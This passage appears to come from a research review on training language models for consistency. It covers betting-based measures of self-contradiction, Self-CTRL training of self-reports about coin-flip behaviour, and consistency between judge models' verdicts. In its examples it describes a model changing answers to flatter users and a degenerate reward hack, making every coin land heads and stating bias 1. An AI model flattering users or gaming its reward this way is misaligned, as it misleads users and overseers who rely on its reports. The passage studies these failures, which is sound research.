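When such a model contradicts itself, the contradiction tends to be about as large as possible. The median profit from betting against the 7B model was zero on questions about capital cities and people's ages, but 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers. The most a trader can make from a pair of claims is 0.5. Among the smaller models, SmolLM3-3B behaved more sensibly and was much more confident about real things than about invented ones. Asking about invented things usefully supplements the profit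 measure, because a model that is sure of its answers about them has no evidence for its certainty.

### Consistency as a general objective

Pres and colleagues want training to reward consistency in general, including consistency unrelated to probability. They define a function that scores how well a set of answers fits together. They propose that training could treat consistency as a strict requirement, add it to the ordinary objective with some weight, or move the model towards the nearest consistent behaviour. In each case they keep an ordinary loss based on individual answers to rule out trivial solutions. Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs show how such solutions arise when that loss is too weak.

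One example from Pres and colleagues is a model that changes its answer to please the user. Each answer may look reasonable alone, and the fault appears only when someone compares the answers given to users with different opinions. Consistency training doesn't always help, and they cite a 2026 experiment in which it made this flattery worse.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a model's statements about its own behaviour. They first trained a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and then asked it to state the biases. Consistency training then rewarded each stated bias by the log probability it gave to the flips the model produced. For coins kept out of this training, the share of variation in the model's own flips explained by the stated biases rose from 24% to 64%.

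This reward is a log score that compares the model's statements with its own behaviour instead of with the world. It worked because training changed only the statements. If training had also changed the flips, the model could have earned the highest possible reward by making every coin always land heads and stating a bias of 1.

Someone must therefore decide which of two conflicting answers should change. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) faced this choice in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, which studies models that judge whether a conversation breaks any of 57 rules. The models were usually more lenient when they saw all the rules together than when they judged each rule separately, and the two methods disagreed on roughly 40% to 80% of conversations. Training one model to make its overall verdicts match its separate ones substantially reduced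 the conflict. Liao and colleagues say that training in the opposite direction would have been equally valid, although it would have produced a more lenient judge.
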